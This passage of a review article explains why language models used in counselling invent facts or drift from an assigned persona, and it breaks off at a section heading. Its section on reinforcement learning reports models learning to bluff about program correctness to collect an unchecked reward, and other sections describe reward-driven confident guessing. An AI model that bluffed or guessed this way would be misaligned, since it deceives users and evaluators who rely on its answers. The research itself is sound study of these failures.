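# Hallucination and inconsistent personas in language models used for counselling: causes and measurement

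## Language models in counselling and the two failures defined

A large language model is a computer program that has learned to produce text from a very large amount of existing text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the best-known services built on such models. People use them, and more specialised products, for comfort, for information about mental illness and for something close to therapy. Trainee counsellors also practise on models that play clients. Two failures recur across these uses. A model sometimes produces false or invented content, which researchers call hallucination. It also sometimes stops behaving as the character that its developers or users set up, which they call persona drift when it happens gradually. Researchers have sometimes treated losing the persona as a kind of hallucination. The two failures overlap, but they need to be defined and measured separately.

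### Four uses

The most widespread use of language models for counselling is through general-purpose chatbots. Refoua, Gigi and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI as a de facto mental health provider*, point out that millions of people now take their troubles to these chatbots, which nobody designed or validated for therapy. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) reports that 10% of US adults ever use a chatbot for emotional support or advice, based on a survey of 17 to 23 February 2026. The share was 20% among adults under 30 and 2% among those aged 65 or over, according to Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026).

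Other estimates are much higher. Refoua and colleagues list a consumer survey across ten markets that found about 54%, but they warn that such estimates come from industry reports, charity polls and academic studies with different samples and different definitions of mental health use. *Toward a Living Meta-Framework for Evaluating Generative AI in Mental Health* cites a figure of 48.7%, but this comes from a non-random sample of 499 US adults who already identified themselves as having a mental health condition. A more reliable estimate exists for young people. In *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health*, McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21 from a nationally representative panel and found that 19.2% had asked a chatbot for advice when sad, angry, nervous or stressed. Of those, 63.3% had told no one, so no parent or clinician was in a position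 to notice if the chatbot gave them a wrong answer.

Products built for therapy form a second group. Refoua and colleagues name Woebot and Wysa, whose makers designed them around particular therapeutic models. Chung, Dyer and Brocki (2023), in *Challenges of Large Language Models for Mental Health Counseling*, found that the language model's role varies among such products. In some, the user talks directly with the model. Others mix free conversation with fixed rules, or use the model mainly to sort incoming messages and pass people on to a human therapist. They also described assistants that draft replies for a therapist, who decides whether to send them. The therapist can therefore catch an invented statement before it reaches the client.

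Other chatbots present themselves as therapists or confidants but are not clinical products. A company or an ordinary user can create one with little more than a written description. *Toward a Living Meta-Framework* notes that a 2024 analysis of OpenAI's GPT Store, where users publish their own chatbots, found many that their makers promoted as emotional support. Such a chatbot may have a name, a manner and a professional history, which may be fictional. The chatbot character Emilie, for example, has invented credentials.

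In the fourth use, the model plays a client seeking help, so that a trainee can practise or a developer can test another chatbot. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) simulate students with ADHD because, as is usual in such work, researchers can rarely recruit enough real people with a condition at a given intensity. They also note that such work assumes the model stays in its role to the end. A simulated beginner who starts answering like an expert makes a usability test meaningless. By the same reasoning, a simulated client whose depression lifts mid-session, for no reason in the conversation, teaches the trainee something false about depression.

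### How a model produces a reply

A language model processes text as tokens, units roughly the size of a word. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next, written P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁) for the nth token. The software picks a token from that distribution, adds it to the sequence and repeats the calculation until the reply ends. The formula has no term for truth, so a true sentence and a false one can both be probable continuations. Chung and colleagues accordingly describe a model's apparent understanding as a prediction of the most probable thing to say in a given context.

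The probabilities come from two broad stages of training. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a huge collection of text, and in doing so picks up grammar, facts and some capacity for reasoning. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) calls the result a completion machine, because it continues whatever text it is given, even if that text is a question. Post-training turns it into a model that answers questions. Developers typically begin with supervised fine-tuning, training the model on pairs of instructions and good responses. They then collect human judgements about which of two responses is better, train a second model to predict those judgements, and adjust the first model so that its responses score well. This last step is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

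A developer can turn a language model into a grief counsellor by writing a system prompt, without retraining the model. The system prompt is a set of instructions placed before the conversation that sets the model's role and rules, such as being warm, asking one question at a time, and never recommending a dose. At each turn, the software gives the model the system prompt, S, and the conversation history, H, which contains the messages so far from both sides. The model draws its reply from P(reply | S, H).

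Unless the product adds retrieved documents or notes from earlier sessions, the history is the model's only source of information about the person who is writing. It includes the model's own earlier replies, along with any mistakes in them. It grows with every turn, while S stays the same length.

### Hallucination

The term "hallucination" comes from psychology, where it means a perception without an outside stimulus. It is awkward in counselling, where some clients have hallucinations in the original sense. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, defend the term because hallucinated text resembles such a perception. It reads fluently and seems to rest on something real, and the reader cannot easily tell that it does not. For counselling, it is useful to define hallucination broadly, as fluent output that is false, invented, or unsupported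 by the conversation or by known facts.

Ji and colleagues classify hallucinations by their relation to a source. For a summary, the source is the original article. For dialogue, it is the conversation so far and any reference passages the developer has supplied. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source. An extrinsic hallucination cannot be checked against the source, which neither supports nor contradicts it.

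Suppose a client named Dana has told a counselling chatbot that her brother died last March. When she writes that she is dreading the anniversary, the chatbot refers to the loss of her sister. This is an intrinsic hallucination, because anyone can see the error by rereading the conversation. Later she asks whether other people find the second year hard, and the chatbot replies that 70% of bereaved siblings feel worse in the second year than in the first. This is an extrinsic hallucination, because nothing Dana has written bears on the figure, and checking it would mean looking for a study.

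Ji and colleagues note that an extrinsic statement may be true, and that true background information can improve a response. They also report that researchers tolerate more extrinsic statements in dialogue than in summaries, because a chatbot has to be engaging as well as faithful. That tolerance developed around small talk about tennis players and hotels, and it is poorly suited to a conversation about medication. But a counsellor who only repeated what the client had already said would be of little use. Nearly all the useful information a chatbot can give about panic, grief or antidepressants is extrinsic, so a high count of extrinsic statements shows very little until someone has checked whether they are true.

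In 2023, Chung and colleagues applied this division to counselling in an early account of the problem. They named five challenges for language models in mental health (hallucination, interpretability, privacy, clinical effectiveness and bias) and put hallucination first because it affects every model, whatever its application. Some of the harm they described could arise anywhere in medicine, when wrong information about disorders, treatments or ways of coping misleads a client or the counsellor who relies on it. They gave equal weight to a harm more particular to therapy. If a model gets an earlier part of the conversation wrong, or attributes to the client a belief the client does not hold, it damages trust in the session, and on their account the therapeutic effect depends on that trust. Dana's chatbot has told her nothing false about grief, but it has shown her that it lost track of the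 one thing she came to talk about.

The argument rests on reasoning and on their experience of building such systems, not on a trial, so it shows how harm could plausibly occur but not how often it does. They did not expect current methods to eliminate hallucination. They recommended retrieving reference documents, fact-checking responses, using human reviewers, and answering suicidal messages with a fixed decision tree outside the model's control.

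The intrinsic/extrinsic division dates from systems that did one job with one source text. Huang and colleagues revised it because people now ask general-purpose models open questions, often without a source text, and the most common errors are about the world. They divide hallucinations into two classes. Factuality hallucinations conflict with real-world facts (factual contradiction) or make claims that cannot be verified against established knowledge (factual fabrication). Faithfulness hallucinations depart from the user's instruction, the context supplied, or the response's own logic. Further invented replies to Dana show how the same material is classified under each scheme.

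| The chatbot's reply | Intrinsic or extrinsic | Factuality or faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Speaks of her sister's death, when she has lost a brother | Intrinsic | Faithfulness: context inconsistency |
| Sets out a five-step plan after she asks it only to listen | No clear place | Faithfulness: instruction inconsistency |
| Assures her that a panic attack cannot stop her heart, then warns that the next one might | Intrinsic, as self-contradiction | Faithfulness: logical inconsistency |
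| Calls sertraline a benzodiazepine, which is a class of sedatives | Extrinsic, if the developer supplied no drug reference | Factuality: factual contradiction |
| Recommends a bereavement helpline that does not exist | Extrinsic | Factuality: factual fabrication |
| Mentions, correctly, that panic attacks usually peak within minutes | Extrinsic | Not a hallucination |

Under the older scheme, an error's category depends on the text the model is given. If the developer adds a drug reference to the prompt, the error about sertraline changes from extrinsic to intrinsic, although Dana reads the same words. The newer scheme reflects the harm more closely because it separates errors about medicine from errors about Dana. Its categories also have unclear boundaries, however. Huang and colleagues count overclaims, which are statements that lack general validity, as fabrications, and counselling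 talk contains many sentences such as "talking about it always helps".

Neither scheme has become standard in health care. Heydari and Alavi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, reviewed 21 sources and found no consensus on the term or on an operational definition, which makes rates from different studies hard to compare. Ni, Qadir and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Prompt Element Level Risk Factors for Hallucinations and Omissions*, give a fair example of a working definition: clinically incorrect statements, or fabricated medical resources that the inquiry does not support. This would cover the imaginary helpline but not the sister. Their test also used single messages with single replies, so it could not detect contradictions between turns.

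### Omission

Some dangerous replies contain no false statement. *Blending Human and LLM Expertise to Detect Hallucinations and Omissions* (Hussain, Malin and colleagues, 2026) gives two made-up exchanges. In one, a user asks which drug doctors commonly prescribe for anxiety, and the chatbot recommends "Anxiolyze-500", an invented drug, with an invented statistic about how many psychiatrists favour it. In the other, a user reports thoughts of self-harm, and the chatbot suggests talking to a trusted friend or relative. This advice is reasonable but leaves out crisis lines, emergency services, any question about immediate safety and any referral to a professional.

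The second failure, omission, is the absence of information that a safe answer needed. Ni and colleagues count an omission even when the user did not ask for the missing information, as someone in a crisis often will not. Researchers record omissions separately from hallucinations because the method for finding them is different. A checker can find hallucinations by testing each claim in a reply, but finding an omission requires first deciding what a good reply would have contained, which takes clinical judgement. In the responses that Ni and colleagues collected from the model Llama 3.3, questions about crisis and suicidality had the highest omission rate of any topic but a lower hallucination rate than average. Reporting only hallucinations would therefore have made the model look safer than usual on the questions where it most often left out necessary information. It would also create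 a perverse incentive, because a chatbot can make fewer false statements by saying less.

### Persona and persona drift

Ji and colleagues define a persona as the character that a dialogue system plays during a conversation, made up of identity, language behaviour and interaction style. In counselling, the definition needs to be slightly broader to include the history and values that the model presents, such as a therapist's training in a certain school or a client's distrust of doctors because of what happened to her mother.

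Every commercial chatbot has a persona, even when nobody has assigned one. As Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Assistant Axis*, a pretrained model can play any number of characters because it can predict what each would say. Post-training then teaches it to play one of them, a helpful, honest and harmless AI that they call the Assistant. A system prompt can assign a further role, but the model can still show signs of being the Assistant. When Lu and colleagues assigned roles such as lawyer, models often took on the work while still introducing themselves as language models.

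Persona drift is a gradual departure, across turns, from the persona that the model was given or trained to have, whereas a single odd reply is a lapse. Researchers differ on where to start measuring drift. Leins and colleagues start from the assigned role. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) starts from the personality specified by the provider. Lu and colleagues likewise start from the model's usual persona, and use the term for slips into harmful or bizarre behaviour that is uncharacteristic of it.

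The same change in behaviour can move a model away from one starting point and towards the other. A simulated client who grows steadily more balanced, articulate and eager to help has drifted from her assigned role, probably towards the Assistant. A general chatbot that begins to address a distressed user as a lover or a prophet has drifted away from the Assistant. A claim that a model "drifted" is therefore incomplete without the starting point. The system prompt provides a written standard for the assigned role, but the default persona is harder to define. *Attractor States* relays an argument by the writer Nostalgebraist that post-training never defines the assistant coherently and leaves an underspecified fictional character for the model to fill in.

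### Where the two failures meet and part

Dialogue researchers wrote about inconsistency before they wrote about hallucination, and Ji and colleagues connected the two. They distinguish a system that contradicts its own earlier utterances from one that contradicts an external source. Their example of the first is a system that gives one name when a user asks "What is your name?" and another when the user asks "May I ask your name?" They consider persona inconsistency one of the most obvious kinds of self-contradiction. Self-contradiction counts as intrinsic hallucination because the dialogue history, which includes the system's earlier utterances, is the source. Contradicting a persona that a developer has written down also counts. Each conversation in the PersonaChat datasets, which researchers built to study persona inconsistency, comes with lines such as "I like to ski", and a reply that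 denies liking to ski contradicts the supplied text. A system prompt that describes a counsellor plays the same role as these lines.

This is right only for persona failures that consist of incompatible statements. A chatbot playing a licensed therapist may keep the same name, warm manner and fictitious career for two hundred turns and still recommend a dangerous dose. Its persona is consistent, but its dosing advice and its claim to hold a licence are false. Conversely, a simulated client may drop its role to explain, correctly, that cognitive behavioural therapy has good evidence for depression. A persona can also drift without making any statement that could be disputed. A counsellor whom the system prompt describes as patient and questioning may, over forty turns, start cheerfully agreeing with whatever the client proposes, and a checker that looks for contradictions between sentences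 would find none.

Simulated clients raise a further difficulty because the model has to invent details about them. A case description may give the client's age, diagnosis and occupation, but the trainee will eventually ask about something it leaves out, such as the client's mother. Under a strict reading of the older definition, every detail the model invents about her is an extrinsic hallucination, but none of them misleads the trainee. The model fails only if the mother conflicts with the case description or with its own earlier answers, or if she could not plausibly have raised this client.

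## Why training produces plausible falsehoods

In May 2025, researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, an advanced openly available model, for the birthday of one of them, Adam Tauman Kalai, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains such errors in two steps. The statistical aim of pretraining leads a model to make such errors even when every training document is true. Later training and testing then reward a confident guess more than an admission of ignorance. The theory concerns language models in general, and three of its four authors worked at OpenAI. A revised version of the paper appeared in *Nature* in April 2026.

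### Generating is harder than judging

False training text, which is plentiful on the internet, is an obvious cause of false output. To show that it is not the only cause, Kalai and colleagues assume error-free training text. They divide all plausible texts into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors, and count "I don't know" as valid. The training text follows a distribution p, which gives errors zero probability. The model learns a distribution p̂, and its generative error rate, err, is the probability that a text it produces belongs to E.

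They then set a second task, which only requires judging. Half the test items come from the training distribution, and half are errors picked uniformly at random. A classifier must label each item valid or invalid. Any language model can do this job if its user applies a simple rule: label a text valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. The share of wrong labels is the misclassification rate, err_iiv (for "Is-It-Valid"). The main result links the two tasks:

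err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The proof considers the two ways of mislabelling a text. A false text is mislabelled when the model generates it with more than the threshold probability, which is at least twice the text's weight in the test. A true text is mislabelled when the model gives it too little probability, and the missing probability must then go to other texts. Valid texts below the threshold can take at most |V|/|E| of it in total, and apart from the correction δ, the rest goes to errors.

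Suppose we apply the formula to a single birthday that the model has no information about. If we ignore the answer "I don't know", one date is right and 364 are wrong. The model gives each date a probability of 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364, and so labels every date invalid. The right date makes up half the test, so the misclassification rate is one half. With δ at zero, the bound is 1 − 1/364, or about 99.7%. The model's real error rate is almost identical, at 364/365.

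The last term, δ, measures a weak form of calibration. Calibration is the agreement between the probability a model gives to statements and how often such statements are true. If T is the set of texts to which the model gives more than the threshold probability, δ is the difference between the total probability the model gives to T and the share of real text that falls in T. A weather forecaster passes a similar test if her average forecast matches how often it rained, counting only the days when she put the chance of rain above some level.

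The usual pretraining objective, cross-entropy, keeps δ small. It is the average of −log p̂(x) over the training text, so the loss is higher when the model gives real text less probability. Suppose a model gives 70% of its probability to T, but only 60% of real text falls there, so that δ is 0.1. Scaling down every probability in T by the same factor and renormalising would lower the loss. Kalai and colleagues show that the slope of the loss with respect to that factor is exactly δ in size. Training lowers the loss until little slope remains, so δ should end up near zero in any model flexible enough to make this adjustment. This is consistent with plots OpenAI published for GPT-4, which show that the model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning.

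A model can avoid all errors by answering "I don't know" to everything, or by reciting only true documents from its training data. Either model would fail at the task of pretraining, which is to match the whole distribution of text. Adding many examples of "I don't know" to the training text does not help either, because the bound already allows for them.

### Facts that appear once

A pretrained model therefore errs more often when valid and invalid statements are harder to tell apart. Spelling follows patterns, so a model trained on enough text can recognise a misspelling that wasn't in its training data, but a person's birthday can't be worked out from their name. For such arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues derive a second lower bound on the error rate from the singleton rate, the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training data divided by the number of training examples.

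The idea comes from Alan Turing's method of estimating how much remains unseen. If 20 of a birdwatcher's 100 sightings were of species she saw only once, the chance that her next sighting is of a new species is about 20%. Similarly, the number of facts that appear once in the training data can be used to estimate how many other facts do not appear at all. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong. The facts seen once are used only for this estimate, and they need not be the ones the model gets wrong.

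The full statement holds with at least 99% probability and includes corrections:

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here sr is the singleton rate, N is the number of training examples, and min|E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. With 100 million examples, the two middle terms come to about two percentage points, so a singleton rate of 20% guarantees an error rate of at least about 18% in a calibrated model. Kalai and colleagues also show that, in this simplified setting, some calibrated model can have an error rate close to the bound. They cite experiments by Miao and Kearns that largely confirm the relationship.

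The singleton rate does not explain every error. Models rarely get a country's capital wrong, as the theory predicts, because capitals appear often in training data. Book and article references also tend to appear repeatedly, on publishers' pages and in other works' bibliographies, yet models have often invented them. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, suggest that the model may be at fault in these cases, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database. They explain letter-counting errors the same way. DeepSeek-V3 repeatedly counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which has one, partly because models process tokens instead of letters. A related model that spelled the word out step by step got it right.

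A hypothetical counselling example illustrates the theory. Suppose Dana, the bereaved client from the previous section, asks a chatbot without web search for the phone number of a small grief clinic in her town. A national crisis line's number appears on thousands of pages, but the clinic's may appear on only one, or on none in the training data. The model has still learned how many digits a phone number has and which area code the town uses, but the remaining digits follow no pattern. It can therefore produce a number with the right length and area code but the wrong remaining digits, and Dana cannot tell that it is wrong until she calls.

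Real conditions are mostly worse than those in the proof, which assumes error-free data and only one way to write each fact. Clinics also move and change their phone numbers. However, a model that can search the web may find the clinic's page. Its response to a failed search depends on later training.

### Why post-training leaves guessing in place

Post-training could correct much of this. Because it no longer has to match the distribution of text, it can teach a model to say "I don't know" where a pretrained model would have guessed a date. Kalai and colleagues accept that such training has reduced hallucination considerably. They argue that hallucination persists because developers compare models on tests that score "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer.

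Suppose a model has a 60% chance of being right. If a correct answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing, a guess has an expected score of 0.6 and "I don't know" scores 0. Guessing still has the higher expected score at 5% confidence, because a wrong answer loses no points. To change this, Kalai and colleagues propose that each test question state a confidence target, t, and that a wrong answer lose t/(1 − t) points. For a 90% target the penalty is 9 points, so a guess at 60% confidence has an expected score of 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 9 = −3.0.

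| Confidence target | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score of a guess at 60% confidence | Score for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | +0.6 | 0 |
| 50% | 1 | +0.2 | 0 |
| 75% | 3 | −0.6 | 0 |
| 90% | 9 | −3.0 | 0 |

Guessing raises a model's expected score exactly when its chance of being right exceeds the target. Exams for people have penalised wrong answers for decades, and some hallucination tests do too. The new part of the proposal is to state the penalty in the question, and to do so in the mainstream tests that developers already compete on.

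Of ten influential tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, uses real conversations with chatbots, which makes it the closest of the ten to counselling. Its scoring guide may still rank an unhelpful "I don't know" below a fair reply with factual errors.

Results on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, show how accuracy can mislead. OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and declined the rest. o4-mini therefore ranks first on accuracy, although it gave more than three and a half times as many wrong answers. GPT-5-mini ranked lower because it declined so many questions. When both models were instructed to make their best guess, it almost stopped abstaining and scored slightly higher than o4-mini, at 21.8% against 20.2%.

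The 2026 version adds an experiment with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice, checked whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they did not. Under ordinary scoring, this check lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 0.49 to 0.42, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. When the instructions stated a penalty of 1 for each error, the check raised GPT-5's score from 0.18 to 0.30, and it helped the other three models as well. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, even though the instructions stated the penalty. They would have scored higher by answering no questions.

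These experiments establish that common scoring favours guessing. They do not show how a leaderboard score changed the training of any particular model, so that link still rests on an argument about how developers behave. Training can also reward guessing directly, because reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers gives a model an incentive to guess when uncertain (*Reaching Beyond the Mode*, 2026). Human preferences may also encourage guessing. Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*, cites experiments by Nirman and colleagues in which many users preferred confident falsehoods to an admission of ignorance. A person rating two replies to Dana could easily prefer the one with a phone number, and would have to dial the number to learn that it was false.

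### Inside models that answer instead of abstaining

The incentive account depends on a model having some internal signal of its own uncertainty, since otherwise no reward could teach it when to abstain. Several studies from 2026 looked for that signal. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) gave models 1,000 multiple-choice questions, first with four options and then with a fifth that let them decline. It reports that internal confidence helps cause abstention, beyond what a question's difficulty or topic would predict.

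Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, asked why models so often answer anyway. They tested ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) on questions that had no definite answer or whose answer the researchers had removed from the supplied text. Before a model wrote anything, they compared its score for the most likely opening of an answer with its score for the most likely opening of an abstention, such as "Unsure". In 97.6% of cases, which score was higher matched whether the model then answered or abstained.

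When an answerable question was paired with an unanswerable one, this margin favoured answering more strongly for the answerable question about 81% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. But it still favoured answering on 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% to 41% across models.

Nguyen and colleagues traced the failure to a small set of components, typically about 5% of those in a model. A model processes text through a sequence of layers. Components that promote an answer tended to act in earlier layers, while those that promote abstention acted later and were often too weak to reverse the earlier components' effect. The researchers amplified each group to test whether it caused the behaviour. Moderately strengthening the abstention components cut unwarranted answers from about 30% to 20%, but raised unwarranted abstentions from 32% to about 42%. A small classifier that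 read the components separately made fewer errors of both kinds, so the models contained more information about whether a question could be answered than their replies reflected.

This is good evidence about unanswerable questions, but Dana's question about the clinic has an answer, which the model failed to learn. Nguyen and colleagues did not study wrong answers to answerable questions. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) comes closer to her case. It reviews experiments on a mechanism that suppresses abstention. When the mechanism does this wrongly, the model hallucinates, and researchers could produce both refusals and hallucinations by intervening on it. Nguyen and colleagues describe related circuits that recognise familiar names. A clinic name that resembles a well-known one could perhaps trigger such a circuit, but nobody has tested this.

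*Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) found that, in a model of classical Chinese, internal signs of uncertainty never led the model to express uncertainty. The model had learned expressions of uncertainty from its training text as a matter of style. This suggests that a model needs further training before "I am not sure" in its replies is any indication of what it knows.

Developers of counselling products also train models to refuse dangerous requests. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) found that refusals for lack of knowledge and refusals for safety share an internal commitment to refuse, and that the features specific to each emerge sharply only in the final layers. If this holds outside the paper's controlled test set, making a chatbot less likely to refuse to discuss self-harm could also make it less likely to admit when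 it doesn't know something.

### When reinforcement learning teaches bluffing

*Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) shows when a reward will teach a model to bluff. In one of its tasks, the model judges whether a short computer program is correct. If the model calls the program buggy, it can supply an input on which the program fails, and a checker can confirm the failure. If it calls the program correct, testing cannot confirm the verdict. The model therefore receives a reward of b for answering "correct", which is not checked, and a reward of r for a bug report that passes the check.

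When a program contains a bug, a model that calls it "correct" is bluffing, but it always earns the reward b because that verdict is not checked. An honest attempt earns r only if the model finds a valid failing input, which happens with probability p, so it earns pr on average. The training method samples several answers to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average, so it should favour honesty when pr is greater than b and bluffing when pr is smaller. One model found a valid input in 73.5% of its attempts. If r is 1, training should favour honesty in that model when b is 0.6 and bluffing when b is 0.8.

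Across seven sets of experiments, no run that started above this threshold ended in collapse, where the model almost never gives the honest answer. However, program-checking runs that started a little above the threshold fell to nearly zero honesty and were still recovering when training stopped. Just below the threshold, the outcome depended on whether the model improved fast enough. On logic puzzles at a ratio of 0.95, all four runs with a real checker fell and then recovered to between 68% and 85% honest. Four matching runs that received the same average reward at random all collapsed, because random reward did not train the model to get better at honest attempts.

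Very large rewards for honesty caused a different error. At a ratio of 3, two models learned to report bugs everywhere, so they labelled only 45% and 52% of correct programs as correct.

A test on school mathematics bears on the scoring proposal. The model scored 0 points for "I don't know" and lost points for a wrong answer. Before training, it was right on 70.1% of the problems it answered. Two training runs collapsed, and the model ended up answering "I don't know" to at least four problems in five. By Bottman and Oblomkov's formula, the scoring in those runs corresponds to a penalty of about 9, the figure for a 90% confidence target. At a penalty of about 3, the model kept answering. A penalty that works well in a test can evidently make a model decline most questions when a developer uses it as a training reward without considering how often the model is right. *Rewarding Intellectual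 Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for abstaining reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance.

After reinforcement learning had led the logic-puzzle models to bluff, a simple classifier that the researchers had fitted to the models' internal activity before that training could still separate the true cases from the false ones. The training had changed what the models reported but had left this distinction intact in their internal activity. All these results come from models with at most 3.8 billion parameters, and Bottman and Oblomkov note that open-ended tasks remain untested. Counselling contains many statements that a rater cannot check, such as "what you describe is ordinary grief". If raters reliably reward such reassurance, the same arithmetic would favour it over an answer that someone could prove wrong.

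### Whether hallucination is unavoidable

Some researchers hold that no training could remove hallucination. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) give one of the strongest versions of this claim in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*. They number all possible models and all possible questions, then define a world in which the right answer to each question differs from the answer given by the model with the same number. Every model is then wrong about at least one question. They add that some problems are undecidable, meaning that no program can solve every case. The standard example is whether a given computer program will ever stop running. A model that must answer yes or no to all such questions will be wrong infinitely often.

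Kalai and colleagues give a counterexample to the claim that all language models must hallucinate. A system that answers only from a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and otherwise says "I don't know", never hallucinates. Their own bound allows this because it restricts only models with a small δ, which measures miscalibration. A system that answers "I don't know" where the training text would have given a date has a large δ, so the bound no longer guarantees any errors. They conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, the calibrated models that pretraining produces. OpenAI's *why language models hallucinate* also points out that models can abstain when uncertain.

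The two sides disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Mohsin and colleagues also show that learning many arbitrary facts takes an impractical number of examples, which agrees with the birthday argument. The two sides differ on whether the system has to answer. Mohsin and colleagues' proof about undecidable problems allows only two outputs, and their first proof uses a world constructed to defeat the models. Neither proof indicates how often a chatbot will be wrong about grief or sertraline. *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) accepts that "I don't know" would avoid many supposedly inevitable errors, and reports a proof that good enough data and training can bring the probability of hallucination arbitrarily close to zero. It still argues that hallucination is inevitable in open-ended conditions, where new questions need not resemble the training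 data.

According to Imamura, in certain formal domains no computable system can both avoid every false answer and answer all the questions it ought to cover. One example is deciding which statements a sufficiently rich mathematical theory proves and which it refutes. A system can always avoid errors by staying silent, so the useful measure is how much it can answer without error. Imamura stresses that this is a worst-case theorem and does not estimate error rates in practice.

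Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, object to the incentive account on other grounds. They argue that the transformer, the design behind current language models, only continues patterns of words and has no internal state that corresponds to not knowing. "I don't know" would then be one more phrase that it produces when the context resembles earlier uses, and no reward could teach it when the phrase is warranted. Nguyen and colleagues' findings count against this, since all ten of their models carried information about whether a question had an answer. But the signal was imperfect, and a better reward cannot supply a fact that a model never learned. Ackermann and Emanuilov propose an external program that checks each claim against a structured store of facts and forces the system to abstain when the check fails. In their tests, it blocked every false answer. This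 result supports adding outside checks and confirms that a complete system can avoid falsehoods by abstaining.

Kalai and colleagues are therefore right that hallucination is not inevitable, but the system they use to show this would be of little use to Dana. A counselling service needs to know how many useful answers it must give up to avoid a false one. *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of factual knowledge, gives some idea of this trade-off. Two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, each described 38.8% of its subjects correctly, but Llama abstained more often and hallucinated on 30.0% of questions, compared with 58.7% for Gemma. Some other models, including GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4, declined to answer about half the questions. *KGHaluBench* recommends "constructive abstention", in which the model says where to find reliable information. For example, a chatbot that could not find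 the clinic's number could refer Dana to her health service's directory.

### Replies without a single correct answer

The clinic's number suits the theory because one answer is right and nearly all others are wrong. In most of a counselling conversation, several different replies could be acceptable. If Dana writes that she cannot decide whether to spend the anniversary with her parents, a good reply might reflect her ambivalence, ask what she fears about the visit, or suggest a short stay. The bound subtracts |V|/|E|, the ratio of valid to invalid replies. This ratio is tiny for a birthday, but if half of all plausible replies to Dana would be acceptable, it equals 1 and the bound guarantees almost nothing. The division into valid and invalid is also doubtful here, since two experienced counsellors might disagree about whether to suggest a short stay.

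Kalai and colleagues acknowledge several of these gaps. Their analysis counts a long reply as a single error whether it contains one falsehood or ten, and it gives no extra weight to a dangerous one. It also cannot account for context missing from the conversation, such as a medical condition the client has not mentioned. It allows only correct answers, errors and abstentions, but a counsellor who is unsure what a client means asks a question, or offers an interpretation and invites correction. In the scoring example, such a question would score zero, the same as an abstention.

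The proposed scoring gives "I don't know" a zero, which is always better than the score for a wrong answer. This causes the most trouble in a crisis. If a client mentions suicide, replying "I don't know" would be a serious omission and could do more harm than a small factual error. A scoring rule for counselling would need a penalty for not answering that depends on what the client has said.

False confidence can also affect the client's thinking. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* cites five experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues (2026), in which 3,132 participants could consult deliberately wrong AI advice. In one experiment, the rate at which people declined to answer fell from 0.44 to 0.03 when the advice was available. The tasks were not therapy, but much of therapy consists of helping people stay undecided for a while, and a chatbot that always has an answer may work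 against that.

The singleton argument also does not explain why a chatbot would refer to Dana's sister when she has lost a brother. That fact is in the conversation, so its rarity in the training data does not matter, and the cause must be how the model uses what it has just read. A model simulating a client, by contrast, has to invent what the case description leaves out. "I don't know anything about my mother" would be a safe answer on a factual test, but here it could break the role or change the client's history.

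## Invented clinical content: how often it appears and under what conditions

Models tend to invent rare and arbitrary facts, but a counselling service cannot tell from this how often its chatbot will do so. The most detailed count comes from Ni and colleagues, who put 2,075 mental health questions to Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter model that Meta released in December 2024. Human annotators found hallucinations in 134 of the answers (6.5%) and omissions in 273 (13.2%).

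### Failures by topic

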